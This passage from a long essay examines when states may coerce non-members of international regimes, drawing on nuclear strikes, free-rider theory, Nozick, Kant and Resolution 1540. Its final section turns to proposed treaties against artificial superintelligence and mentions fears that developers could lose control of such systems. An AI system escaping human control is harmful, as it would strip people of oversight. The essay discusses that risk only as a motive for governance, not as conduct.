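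Fuhrmann also reports that states are more likely to attack a nuclear programme when they have a history of violent conflict with the state running it, and when that state is an autocracy. Treaty membership is not among the factors he lists. Osirak was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it, and Israel did not attack Algeria even though some suspected Algeria of wanting nuclear weapons.

### Why some programmes end and others go into hiding

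Destroying the main plant delays a programme, but what happens next depends on whether the government can find another way to get a bomb. Iraq had the money, scientists and foreign suppliers to change its method, and some suppliers in West Germany provided centrifuge technology. Syria relied on a North Korean design and had no known alternative to its reactor. Years before the 2025 strikes, Fuhrmann pointed out that Iran had several important sites, and he thought an attack there was therefore much less likely to succeed than one on a single plant. Iran still has trained people and, unless the strikes destroyed it, its enriched uranium.

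An attack can also persuade a leader that only a bomb will prevent the next one, which gives the leader good reason to hide the work. After the raid on Osirak, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter noted that Iran and North Korea also learned from the raid to disperse and conceal their facilities.

A strike can also leave outsiders knowing less about the programme. In Syria it made little difference to what inspectors knew, because they had never known about the reactor. Iraq kept admitting inspectors after 1981, but only to places where it was no longer doing the important work. In Iran, inspectors measured the stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram until the bombing began, and they have had no reliable figure since.

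Outsiders learned the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, and the extent of Syria's only after Assad fell. They may be unable to tell whether the strikes on Iran worked until its government lets inspectors back in or loses power.

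## Whether a free-riding state may be made to pay

Governments defend air strikes by pointing to a danger, but many states that stay out of a regime threaten nobody. They benefit from what its members provide and contribute nothing. Suppose a rich country gave no money to the smallpox campaign, then stopped vaccinating its children once the disease was gone. It would have saved money because of other countries' work, and would have harmed no one except by failing to help. The countries that paid might well think it owed them something. Whether they could make it pay depends on whether it really did owe them and whether they had any right to collect.

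Most real hold-outs also do some harm, but considering a pure free rider separately makes it easier to see how much pressure unfairness alone can justify.

### The argument from fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard argument against free riders in 1955, and John Rawls took it up in 1964 as the "duty of fair play", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). Hart argued that people who limit their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. In its usual form, the principle applies only if the enterprise is reasonably just and benefits everyone in it.

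On this view, a free rider does wrong even if the enterprise succeeds without its help. A small country that paid nothing toward the smallpox campaign, for example, would owe its share to the countries that paid theirs, even if its money would have made no difference.

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a resident of a neighbourhood with 364 other adults, who find a public-address system and assign everyone one day a year to play music, read the news and tell stories. The resident never agreed to this but sometimes opens a window and enjoys the broadcasts. After 138 days the resident's turn comes. Nozick thought there was plainly no duty to take it. The resident might rather have no broadcasts than give up a day for them, and the neighbours cannot create an obligation just by starting a programme and assigning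 days. A group of governments could likewise set up a regime, work out every country's share, and demand payment from a state that never joined.

Nozick considered amending the principle so that it binds only people whose benefit exceeds the cost of their share, where the cost includes the best other use of their time. He still objected that the person who gains least might have to do as much as those who gain most, and that someone might refuse in order to win support for a different plan, which co-operating would make harder to achieve. A government that stays out of a weak climate treaty because it wants a stricter one is in that second position.

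Robert Nozick described a man who throws books into other people's houses and then demands payment. The demand is even weaker if he throws them because he likes the exercise. Members of a regime often act largely for their own benefit too. Rich countries, for example, had their own reasons for eradicating smallpox abroad. An outsider could reply that it need not pay for what members were doing for themselves.

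Members who want to impose sanctions on a free-riding state must show more than that it owes them a share, because a debt does not by itself settle whether anyone may collect it by force. Hart thought that a person who is owed an action has the right to compel it. In Nozick's counterexample, Ann promises to help Ben only after he promises never to force her, so she owes him the help but he may not compel it. Governments do something similar when they accept a treaty's duties without accepting any court's power to rule on them.

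### Accepting a benefit and merely receiving it

The American philosopher A. John Simmons kept the principle of fair play but applied it only to people who accept a benefit, not to those who merely receive one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he regarded most of what a state provides, such as security from crime and invasion, as "open" benefits. Unlike an ambulance, which people choose to call, these cannot be avoided without great inconvenience. Simmons allowed that people can accept even an open benefit if they know that it comes from others' co-operation and think it worth what they must contribute. He doubted that many citizens do, since they tend to think they buy public services from the government with their taxes.

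Governments can meet this test more easily than citizens can. They employ officials to work out what a treaty is worth, and they know that the benefit comes from other states' efforts, because there is no world government to buy it from. David Lefkowitz, an American philosopher, argued in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law* (2011) that states can accept benefits in Simmons's sense, and that only those that do have a duty of fair play. The state must believe that it gains on balance, so a government that sincerely thinks a treaty is not worth its share of the burden owes nothing, even if it is wrong.

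A government that wants to avoid paying has an obvious reason to say that the benefit is worth nothing to it. Lefkowitz acknowledged that a very implausible claim may be a lie, and that this raises the question of who bears the burden of proof, especially if others mean to use coercion. What a government says at home may help show whether its claim is sincere. If it has told its parliament how much money it saves on smallpox vaccine, for example, it can hardly tell the eradication campaign's donors that eradication was worth nothing to it.

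Lefkowitz took a different view of benefits that members can withhold. A state outside a treaty that tries to get such benefits may take on a moral duty to follow the treaty's terms, even though it has no legal duty to do so. India is an awkward example. It sought the nuclear trade that the NPT offers its members while keeping its weapons, but the suppliers knowingly exempted it, so it took only what they had agreed to give. The NPT parties that had given up the option of nuclear weapons in return for the same trade had a better complaint.

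George Klosko, an American political theorist, rejected the requirement of acceptance. He argued that people who merely receive a good owe a fair share if the good is worth their effort, if it is indispensable to a satisfactory life, and if the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's broadcasts are too trivial to meet these conditions. Freedom from smallpox and protection from ultraviolet radiation easily meet them. A treaty that keeps up the price of coffee would not meet them, even if some outside growers gained from it.

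Simmons replied that Klosko had abandoned fairness for a disguised duty to help supply essential goods. If the duty comes from having benefited, a poor country that gains a lot may owe a lot, whereas a duty that comes from other people's need falls mainly on countries that can afford to help, whether or not they gain. Simmons's reading would therefore leave a rich hold-out with less excuse and a poor one with more. Klosko concedes that no theory of political obligation is generally accepted, which is a good reason for members to be cautious about using any of them to justify pressure.

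### When the debtor is a state

Most differences between states and neighbours weaken the claim that a free-riding state may be made to pay. One is that a government might not represent its people. If a dictator accepts a treaty's benefits, the citizens who would have to pay had no say. If he refuses them, outsiders learn little about what the benefits are worth to those citizens.

A country may also value the good less than the members do. Ozone loss has been much smaller over the tropics than near the poles, so a tropical country had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol than Norway did. If the country was also poor, paying its share might have meant spending less on hospitals.

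Some countries also bear little blame for the problem. Sometimes the good that members provide is only an end to harm they were causing, and they cannot charge others for that. Rich countries had used most of the world's CFCs, so a country that had used almost none owed them little for stopping. This argument does not apply to smallpox, which no government had created. Anna Stilz, a political philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a related argument in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (2024), that a state's duty to help keep other countries habitable grows with its own responsibility for climate damage.

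The terms of the treaty also matter. Lefkowitz thought that no state can owe a contribution to a clearly unjust scheme, just as a member of the Mafia cannot have an obligation to commit murder for it.

### Whether a legitimate regime needs every state's consent

An institution is legitimate, as philosophers usually use the term, if it has the right to make rules and penalize breaking them. On the consent view, it has that right only if states have agreed to it. Requiring consent protects weak states from rules that strong ones write. It also accommodates states that have much more at stake than others. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, counted this as an advantage over a world democracy, because states can judge for themselves which agreements to enter.

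In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane rejected consent as the standard for legitimacy. They pointed out that many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would give such governments a veto. Consent also doesn't always protect the weak, since a poor country that would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization hardly joins it freely. Buchanan and Keohane thought weak states had more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than within them.

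They proposed three tests instead. An institution must be minimally acceptable morally, meaning it must not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. It must also have integrity, meaning its conduct must match its stated aims and procedures. Their example of failed integrity was the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to buy food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

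The more fully an institution meets these tests, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, and it can be legitimate despite a weakness in one. Buchanan and Keohane also wanted institutions to justify their policies publicly and give outside critics the information to challenge them. They still strongly presumed that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, though not of every such state.

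The Montreal Protocol does well by these standards. The cuts it requires violate nobody's basic rights, no rival arrangement would have protected the ozone layer better, and its parties publish their decisions and consult expert panels. The Security Council does worse on integrity because of the veto.

An institution that passes these tests does not have an unlimited right to coerce. Buchanan and Keohane observed that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power, and they thought people had reasons to comply with a legitimate institution's rules, or at least not to interfere with it. For a state that has not joined, the requirement not to interfere is much easier to defend. The state could stay out of a legitimate regime, but it should not threaten other governments to stop them joining.

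Stilz would add that outsiders must have a say in the rules. If the United States, the European Union and China wrote good climate rules and imposed them on everyone, other countries could still object that these powers had made themselves the world's legislators. This is close to the loss that Krisch described. The objection also counts against Nordhaus's climate club if a few rich members set the price and everyone else can only accept it or pay the tariff.

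Stilz also would not let an unreasonable refusal block a regime. The American philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that refusing consent has no effect if the refusal was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the difficulty that the reasons for calling the refusal wrong may then be enough to establish the duty without consent.

### Refusing, penalising and punishing

Members can put pressure on an outsider in three ways, which people often confuse. They can refuse to trade with it in things the regime covers, penalise it on unrelated matters, or punish it.

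Members that refuse to buy an outsider's CFCs are deciding what they themselves will buy, so they do not need its consent. They must still keep any promise they have made to trade with it.

A penalty on unrelated matters is harder to justify. Nordhaus's tariff would apply to everything an outsider sells, and in the shipping dispute the United States threatened to restrict visas. Stilz argues that one state interferes with another when it deliberately imposes force or costs to make the other follow its judgement. Offering a mutually beneficial deal is not interference, because the other state is free to decline. She thinks interference can be right if it serves a morally required purpose and many states have authorised it. Members then don't need the target's consent, but they must show that the target has a duty it cannot reasonably refuse. The arguments about fair play make such a duty difficult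 to show for a pure free rider.

Punishment makes a state suffer for what it has done. It requires a rule that bound the state and a body with authority to judge the state. A state that never joined a treaty has not broken the treaty's rules, so the members cannot punish it for staying out unless it has consented to their authority in some other way, as UN members have consented to the Security Council's authority. The tuna commission's import bans were not punishments in this sense, because the commission lifted them when governments changed their practices.

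The same act can fall under more than one of these headings. Lefkowitz, in *New Philosophy for International Legal Skepticism*, notes that a community may enforce its law by denying an offender the benefits of co-operation. Members who stop trading with a party that broke its promises are enforcing the treaty against it, whereas if they stop trading with a state that never joined, they are declining to deal with it. But if the members make up almost the whole market, an outsider may have no reasonable alternative to joining, and the refusal begins to resemble a penalty.

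A useful test is whether the members would still have reason to keep the restriction if they knew the outsider would never join. A ban on importing CFCs and the European Union's charge on carbon in imported steel both pass, because they keep imports from undoing the members' own cuts. A tariff on all of an outsider's goods fails, because its only purpose is to change the outsider's decision.

### An import ban on a poor country

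An invented case shows how much the terms of a ban matter. Suppose a treaty requires each member to launch weather balloons every day and publish the readings. Every station improves the forecasts, which anyone can read. A poor country stays out but still gets storm warnings worth $6 million a year. Running its own stations would cost $4 million a year, which it now spends on clinics worth $15 million a year to its people. The members then threaten to ban imports of its clothing, which would cost its workers $20 million a year in wages.

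On a simple comparison, the country should pay, since the warnings are worth more than the stations cost. But it would have to close the clinics to pay, and they are worth far more than the warnings. Nozick would say the country owes nothing. Klosko's account would probably excuse it too, because $4 million is a much heavier burden for this country than for a rich one.

The members could soften the ban by paying for the stations. They could also exempt a country that runs the stations without signing the treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol exempts non-parties that comply.

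| Terms that go with the ban | What the country must do to keep selling clothes | Result compared with having no treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sign, and pay for the stations | $9 million a year worse off |
| Exemption only | Pay for the stations, but need not sign | $9 million worse off |
| Compensation only | Sign, while members pay for the stations | $6 million better off |
| Both | Run the stations at members' expense, but need not sign | $6 million better off |

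Without compensation, the country would still give in, because staying out under the ban would leave it $14 million worse off. The members would have forced it into an arrangement that leaves its people poorer than if the treaty had never existed, so they could hardly claim to be collecting payment for a benefit. The exemption by itself protects the government's freedom not to sign, but does not help the clinics.

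With compensation, the country loses nothing by co-operating, so its refusal needs some other explanation. Stilz similarly thinks a poor country may reasonably insist on coal when it has no alternative, but not once others offer help to build renewable power. If the members also offer the exemption, the country cannot complain that they are forcing their institutions on it.

Even then the ban on clothing remains doubtful. Clothes have nothing to do with weather balloons, and the workers who would lose their wages did not make the decision. The members could instead withhold their more detailed forecasts until the country shared its readings. They should not withhold storm warnings, since people could die without them.

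### When pressure can be defended

Pressure on a pure free rider is easiest to defend when the good is worth more to its people than anything else they could do with their share of the cost. Otherwise they owe nothing for it. The main difficulty is deciding who estimates the benefit. The outsider has a reason to understate it, the members have a reason to exaggerate it, and a neutral panel could not bind the outsider without its consent.

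The members should also base the outsider's share on its means and its part in causing the problem, and help it if it is poor. Such help can reward bad behaviour, as the Montreal Protocol's fund sometimes did. Nozick had a partial answer, devised for bans on risky activities: those who impose a ban should compensate for the disadvantage it causes, but need not pay whatever the other side could demand for agreeing. In practice, a government that can get more by holding out usually does so.

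An outsider that does as much as the members should lose nothing by not signing. But it still free-rides on the regime's inspectors, scientists and staff, whom the members pay. The members could reasonably ask it for a fee, but they would also judge whether its efforts were equivalent, as they do under the Protocol.

Outsiders should have had a real chance to help write the rules, for the reasons Stilz gives. Including them can be slow. The International Maritime Organization is open to almost every state, and its members have still not adopted a charge on shipping emissions, while a few large economies could have begun one among themselves.

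No measure that members take against a free-riding state should deprive its people of food, medicine or a basic livelihood. A cruel government might then use its people's poverty to avoid paying, but the people never chose to take on the debt, and members should not hurt them further to collect it.

Finally, the members should restrict only trade that concerns the regime, and only in ways they would have reason to keep even if the outsider never joined. This condition gives up the most leverage. It rules out tariffs like Nordhaus's, which he preferred to duties on carbon alone because he thought those too weak. Some global public goods also have no related trade to restrict. For example, a rich country that gave nothing to the smallpox campaign would have faced only criticism.

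## Whether a state may be stopped from endangering others

A government that pays nothing towards eradicating smallpox can say that it has harmed no one. China could not say that in 1976, when rain carried radioactive iodine from its nuclear test onto American pastures. The case for coercing a state that endangers others rests on the harm it may do, so it doesn't matter whether the state accepted a benefit. But coercion raises other difficulties, because most risks never turn into harm, and a government that uses force to end a risk may kill people who would never have hurt anyone.

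### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick thought free riders usually owe nothing, but he allowed a community to forbid some of the risky things outsiders do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagined a territory without a government, where most people hire one large firm, a "protective association", to defend their rights and punish anyone who violates them. A few independents refuse and enforce their own rights, but they may punish the wrong person or punish too harshly. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher on whom Nozick drew, held that nobody may force a person into civil society, so the independents do no wrong by staying out. They are in much the same position as a hold-out state.

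The association could wait until an independent had punished an innocent client and then demand compensation, but by then the client might be dead. Nozick thought the association could step in beforehand if the harm was probable enough, even if it wasn't certain. It may forbid independents from using unreliable methods of justice on its clients, because such methods endanger people even when they pick out the guilty. But it has no right to force independents to join.

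Nozick found no principled way to say how much risk is too much. A rule could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid anything above a fixed figure, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people would count the same as killing a thousand for certain. But the tradition he worked in treats even the theft of a penny as a violation of rights. Since it sets no minimum for certain harms, it cannot supply one for merely possible harms. Small risks from many sources, such as fallout or greenhouse gases, are even harder to judge. Each may be slight enough to permit while the total is alarming, and people with no common government have nobody entitled to decide which to allow.

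Those who forbid an act merely because it is risky may also owe compensation to the person they restrict. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If his neighbours forbid him to drive, they must compensate him for the disadvantage. If a car would have cost him $4,000 a year and taxis cost $7,000, they owe him $3,000 a year. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who must give up a dangerous process but has other ways to make a living, because neither is left worse off than people normally are.

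Nozick argued that neighbours may have the right to forbid someone's risky driving only on condition that they pay him, so they need not choose between forbidding it without payment and leaving him alone. He also denied that the driver can name his price, because someone who buys a neighbour's promise not to endanger him is no better off than if the neighbour had never existed, just like someone who pays a blackmailer. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called this treatment of risk "radically mistaken" and thought its errors showed the limits of reasoning from a world without government.

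### From neighbours to states

The association's ban leaves independents unable to defend themselves against its clients, so it must protect them, at a reduced price if they are poor. A state that may not build nuclear weapons similarly loses one way of deterring its enemies, and the natural compensation is a promise of protection. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a ban would leave an ordinary country no worse off than normal, and under Nozick's principle it would be owed nothing. Pakistan would have a better claim, because it has a nuclear-armed rival next door. So would a poor country that had to stop burning coal while much of the world still relied on it.

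Nozick expected the duty to pay compensation to act as a check on bans. If a ban harms the people it restricts more than it benefits the people it protects, those it protects will not be willing to compensate those it restricts, and the ban will lapse. This check is weak between states, because a powerful group of states can impose a ban and refuse to pay.

Restraining a state also differs from restraining a person. A driving ban falls on the epileptic who would have driven, but an embargo or a bomb mostly harms people who had no part in their government's decision. Compensation may never reach them, and the government could spend it on another weapon.

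The most serious difference is that Nozick's association has no rival. Its strength makes it the only body that can act on its own view of what is dangerous, and he conceded that it would tend to find its own methods reliable and everyone else's defective. Several great powers can each act on such a view. Nozick offered no solution to a dispute between two groups that are each convinced their own procedures are safe and the other's dangerous. He thought a neutral procedure was unlikely to settle it, because each group might prefer fighting to accepting an adverse ruling.

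### Kant on forcing others into law

Immanuel Kant gave individuals a stronger right against outsiders than Nozick did. He argued in a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a neighbour who shares no common law with me harms me just by being near, since nothing guarantees my safety from him. I may require him to enter a legal order with me or to move away. If the same were true of states, a regime's members could coerce a state merely for not joining, and that state could not move away as a person could.

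Kant writes that states harm one another by being near each other, and that each can and ought to demand that the others enter a constitution like a civil one. But he denies that others may force them into it, because states already have law within their borders and have "outgrown" coercion by others who act on their own idea of right. He recommends a voluntary league that would gradually expand. Yet he adds that reason requires a world republic, and that the league is a substitute because states do not want the republic.

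Many readers have found this inconsistent, since Kant usually held that unwillingness excuses no one from what reason requires. In 1793 he had called for "enforceable public laws to which each state must submit" (quoted in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*).

The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld (2004) argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant kept a world federation as his ideal and denied only that anyone may force states to join it. Individuals without law have no secure rights to lose, so even a bad state is an improvement for them. Citizens of an existing state may already have such rights, which a forced union could destroy because the strongest states would set its terms.

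If Kleingeld rested her case on that danger, just states would be free to conquer despotic ones for their people's good. Her main reason is that citizens ought to make their own laws, and people who want to be rid of a tyrant may still not want to join this particular federation. The philosopher Thomas Carson had suggested that the nuclear powers could agree on a world state and compel the rest to join. Kleingeld replies that the people compelled would have lost their political autonomy.

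Other readers of Kant dispute her account. Bernstein (2014), in *The Rights of States, the Rule of Law, and Coercion*, agrees that Kant opposed war as a means to peace, but disagrees that he did so because paternalism is wrong. According to Mikalsen (2010), Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka think Kant does let states use force to coerce others.

If Kleingeld is right, Kant's argument protects a state from having to join, but other states need not tolerate every danger it creates. One of Kant's examples is a government that borrows without limit to pay for its wars. Its bankruptcy would injure other states through no fault of theirs, and he thought they were at least justified in allying against it. He also forbade forcible interference in another state's constitution, and ruled out punitive war because no state is another's superior. So states may unite against a danger, but may not take over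 the government that causes it.

### How close a threat must be

Preventive force is the hardest case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state need not wait until an attack is imminent to strike first, provided the threat is sufficient. The enemy must clearly intend injury, it must be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He used this test to defend Israel's first strike on Egypt in 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, but he rejected wars against a country merely because it was growing stronger.

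Nozick drew a similar line. He argued that if a country is about to use a device with a 2.5 per cent chance of inflicting the damage of a war on its neighbour, the neighbour may strike first. But if the country is only arming, and neutral experts put the chance that it will eventually attack at the same 2.5 per cent, the neighbour may not strike. He suggested that the difference is that in the second case the harm depends on a wrong decision that the government has not made and may never make.

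On Nozick's view, others may forbid an open-air nuclear test or a laboratory that might leak a virus, because these endanger people without any further decision to do wrong. A bomb in a bunker would harm them only after such a decision, so they may not forbid it, at least if its owner has a defensive reason for having it. Nozick accepted that neighbours must leave such a government alone even though they will be weaker if it later attacks them.

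That is a lot to ask when the weapon could destroy a city, which is why governments find the last-window argument attractive. Walzer himself wrote in 2002 that weapons of mass destruction may have narrowed the gap between answering an imminent attack and preventing a distant one. Part of the danger of a nuclear arsenal also falls on the other side of Nozick's line, because accidents and theft can happen without the government deciding to attack. But every arsenal carries that danger, including those of the enforcing states.

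### Two proposals for acting early

After the invasion of Iraq, the American foreign-policy scholars Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a rule for stopping dangerous governments sooner. *A Duty to Prevent* (Feinstein and Slaughter 2004) argued that states together have a duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from rulers who face no checks at home, because nobody inside the country can restrain such a ruler and outsiders may discover the danger too late. The duty would apply whether the ruler had cheated on a treaty, left it or slipped through a gap in the rules, so it would cover states that never joined as well as violators.

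Most of the listed measures stop well short of force, such as barring a government from civilian nuclear programmes, cutting off its finance, and prosecuting its leaders for crimes against humanity. Where a government wants a bomb for deterrence, others might offer it security assurances, which is close to the compensation Nozick's principle requires. A global or regional organisation should make the decision.

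The most contentious part of Feinstein and Slaughter's proposal is that it would move the burden of proof from the accusers to the suspected state. In 2003 the United States had to argue that Iraq held forbidden weapons. Under their rule, the nature of Saddam's government and his determination to get such weapons would have been enough for the Security Council to single Iraq out, send in large numbers of inspectors and seek his prosecution.

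Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter's "A Duty to Prevent" (2004) proposes a collective duty to stop rulers whose power is unchecked at home from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. It models this duty on the "responsibility to protect", set out in 2001 by an international commission that wanted other states to act when a government fails to protect its own people from catastrophe. Gareth Evans, the commission's co-chair, had hoped to find nothing to object to in the proposal, but he did object, in a commentary titled "Uneasy Bedfellows" (2004).

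Buchanan and Keohane, whose tests of legitimacy do not require every state's consent, argued in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that preventive war can be justified only within institutions that protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack. Governments that want to attack would have to make their case beforehand and accept an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if the review found that they had been wrong. Governments that rejected a proposed attack would also be held accountable, so they too could face penalties if they had blocked a necessary one.

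### Mistakes, abuse and innocent people

Both proposals depend on knowing which governments are dangerous, and errors in identifying them can easily outnumber successes. Suppose 100 governments have suspicious programmes and four of them intend to attack. If intelligence agencies identify three of the four and wrongly suspect 12 of the other 96, a policy of acting on every warning would produce 15 strikes, 12 of them on countries that planned no attack.

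Nozick held that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain fact holds, people may not do it until they have established that fact from the best position they could feasibly be in. The invasion of Iraq failed that test, because the United States and Britain attacked when they could have sent in more inspectors. In *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter conceded that none of her criteria had been fully met, above all because no one had found weapons of mass destruction. She compared a state that intervenes to the police, who need a warrant before they search.

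The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that consensus for another preventive war would be "close to impossible" after Iraq. That was largely right, but Israel and the United States attacked Iran without consensus in 2025 and 2026.

Powerful states may also use a rule of prevention selectively. Steinberg (2005) recalls in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* that critics called the 2002 American doctrine dangerous and destabilising. Feinstein and Slaughter wanted collective decisions partly to avoid such unilateral action, but they limited the duty they proposed to cases where it could do some good. They said it covered North Korea but not China, "or even Mao's" China. This limit is sensible advice about when to act, but it also gives a feared government a reason to become too strong to coerce.

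Buchanan and Keohane's scheme deals with abuse better, because a government that expected to pay for a false alarm would check its evidence more carefully. Someone would still have to collect the payment if the attacker were a permanent member of the Security Council, and a rich attacker might find the price acceptable. Their later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, examines whether the Council is a legitimate judge of military action and proposes that states could agree in advance to intervention on their own territory. This respects consent, but the governments that others fear most are the least likely to sign.

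The third objection is that preventive force kills people who have attacked nobody, such as the French technician who died in the strike on Osirak. The objection would remain even with perfect intelligence and honest enforcers. Banta (2018), a critic of these schemes, describes them as attempts to reconcile preventive war with the equal moral worth of all human beings. If everyone counts equally, the people near the target count as much as those the strike protects, and those who are killed cannot be compensated.

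Nozick's discussion of preventive detention shows how demanding the ordinary standard for preventive restraint is. If a community locks up a man because it predicts that he will commit a crime, it must compensate him for the disadvantage, and Nozick thought this might require a guarded resort pleasant enough for others to want to live there. He concluded that almost no preventive restraint would be legitimate. A government that wants to bomb a building because of what its owners may decide later has much more to justify. The objection is much weaker against refusing to sell reactor parts or sending in inspectors, because these measures kill nobody.

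### Enforcers that keep their own weapons

Under Article VI of the NPT, every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring such negotiations to a conclusion. All five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, so it looks hypocritical for them to police other states.

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise from the nuclear powers can complain that the promise was broken. India cannot, because it never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was promised nothing under it. India's better complaint is that the rule is unequal. Kant described equality among citizens as a relationship in which nobody can bind another without submitting to a law that could bind him in the same way. The nuclear powers ask India to accept a ban that they do not accept themselves.

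Nozick asked what right anyone has to force others not to do what he does himself. He considered the reply that each party can be surer of its own peaceful intentions than of the other's. But, recalling the historian Lord Acton's remark that power corrupts, he wondered whether any of us can be confident of how we would behave in a dominant position.

None of this makes an outsider's weapons less dangerous. If a drunk driver takes another drunk driver's keys, he is a hypocrite, but pedestrians are safer. Most of the people a new nuclear power would endanger live in countries that have no nuclear weapons and have kept their promises, and the enforcers' bad behavior does not weaken those people's claim to protection.

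The hypocrisy therefore weakens the enforcers' standing but does not defeat the case for enforcement. Nuclear-armed states are poorly placed to condemn an outsider or to judge it impartially, and others have good reason to be slow to help them. The objection is stronger when the enforcer's own arsenal is the reason the outsider wants a bomb, because the enforcer has then helped to create the danger and so owes the outsider at least a credible assurance that it will not attack. States without nuclear weapons are not open to the charge of hypocrisy, which is a reason to give them a larger part in deciding which states are dangerous and what to do about them.

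### A checklist applied to two cases

These arguments suggest six questions to ask before coercing a state over a risk. The two cases below are at opposite ends of the range of severity. Neither is a strike on a hold-out, since Iraq was a party to the NPT and Resolution 1540 applied to every state.

| Question | Israel's raid on Iraq, 1981 | Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| How grave is the possible harm? | Nuclear attack on a small country | Terrorist attack with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
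| How probable is it? | Low for years, and dependent on further Iraqi decisions | Unknown, though smugglers had already sold nuclear technology to governments |
| Can the measure be reversed? | No | Yes, but a permanent member can veto repeal |
| Had milder means failed? | No | The measure was itself mild |
| Was there an impartial judge? | Not beforehand; the Council condemned the raid afterwards | The Council voted unanimously after an open debate, but its permanent members have nuclear weapons and vetoes |
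| Was there compensation? | The Council recognised Iraq's claim but ordered no payment | The Council invited states to help those that lacked means, without requiring it |

The raid does well only on the gravity of the threat, which cannot settle the matter alone because almost any nuclear programme would pass that test. Israel wanted to avoid bombing a running reactor, which gave it a deadline but did not show that other means had failed. If Iraq had expelled the inspectors and French technicians, and France had kept supplying fuel anyway, the answers on probability and milder means would have been much closer to Israel's view, though the raid would still have lacked a judge.

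Resolution 1540 is easier to justify because it demanded less. It let the hold-outs keep their weapons, and nobody would die if the Council had misjudged the danger. The case for it is still incomplete on Nozick's terms. As he first stated it, his principle would protect an act that only makes other people's crimes easier, such as publishing the plans of bank alarms, and he left the hardest such cases open. A government that leaves plutonium poorly guarded is doing something similar, although few people would want to wait for a theft before intervening.

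The resolution is weakest on who acts as judge, for the reasons Pakistan gave at the time, and on compensation. Poor countries had to pay for laws and border controls against a danger that rich countries feared more. Most poor countries had no weapons programmes, so a firm promise of help would have cost little compared with what it protected.

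## How proposed AI agreements treat states that do not sign

Resolution 1540 ordered states to guard weapons and materials that already existed. Some researchers now want governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they fear that its makers would lose control of it. There is no binding global agreement on AI, so no state is yet a party or a hold-out, but several proposals contain rules for states that would not sign.

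### Why one hold-out matters

An agreement against ASI is more like the campaign against smallpox than a climate treaty, because one developer outside it could undo the work of all the rest. When a country stays out of a climate treaty, the others lose only its share of the cuts. The temptation to stay out is greater than it was with smallpox, since a government that doubts the danger of ASI may expect wealth and military power from building it, while no country gained from letting smallpox spread.

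Other developers are not far behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models, which companies run on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It matches each open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a wider gap in cybersecurity skills, of six to seven months.

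Because anyone can download these models, a state outside an agreement could start from their level without training anything itself. Its progress from there is harder to predict. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, and if the leaders stopped, the others would have nobody to imitate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit that has long warned about ASI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone halted advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the two countries' level in a couple of years.

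Hold-outs could also weaken the members' commitment. A firm in a non-party state could train larger models than its competitors in member states and take their customers. Those competitors would press their governments to leave, and governments that were still deciding would have a reason to wait. Each government that waited would add to the losses of those that had joined, and membership could unravel, much as it does below the threshold in Barrett's tipping model. This could happen even if nobody outside the agreement came close to ASI.

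### What governments have done so far

Official steps between states have been small. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. Xi urged safeguards during the visit, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

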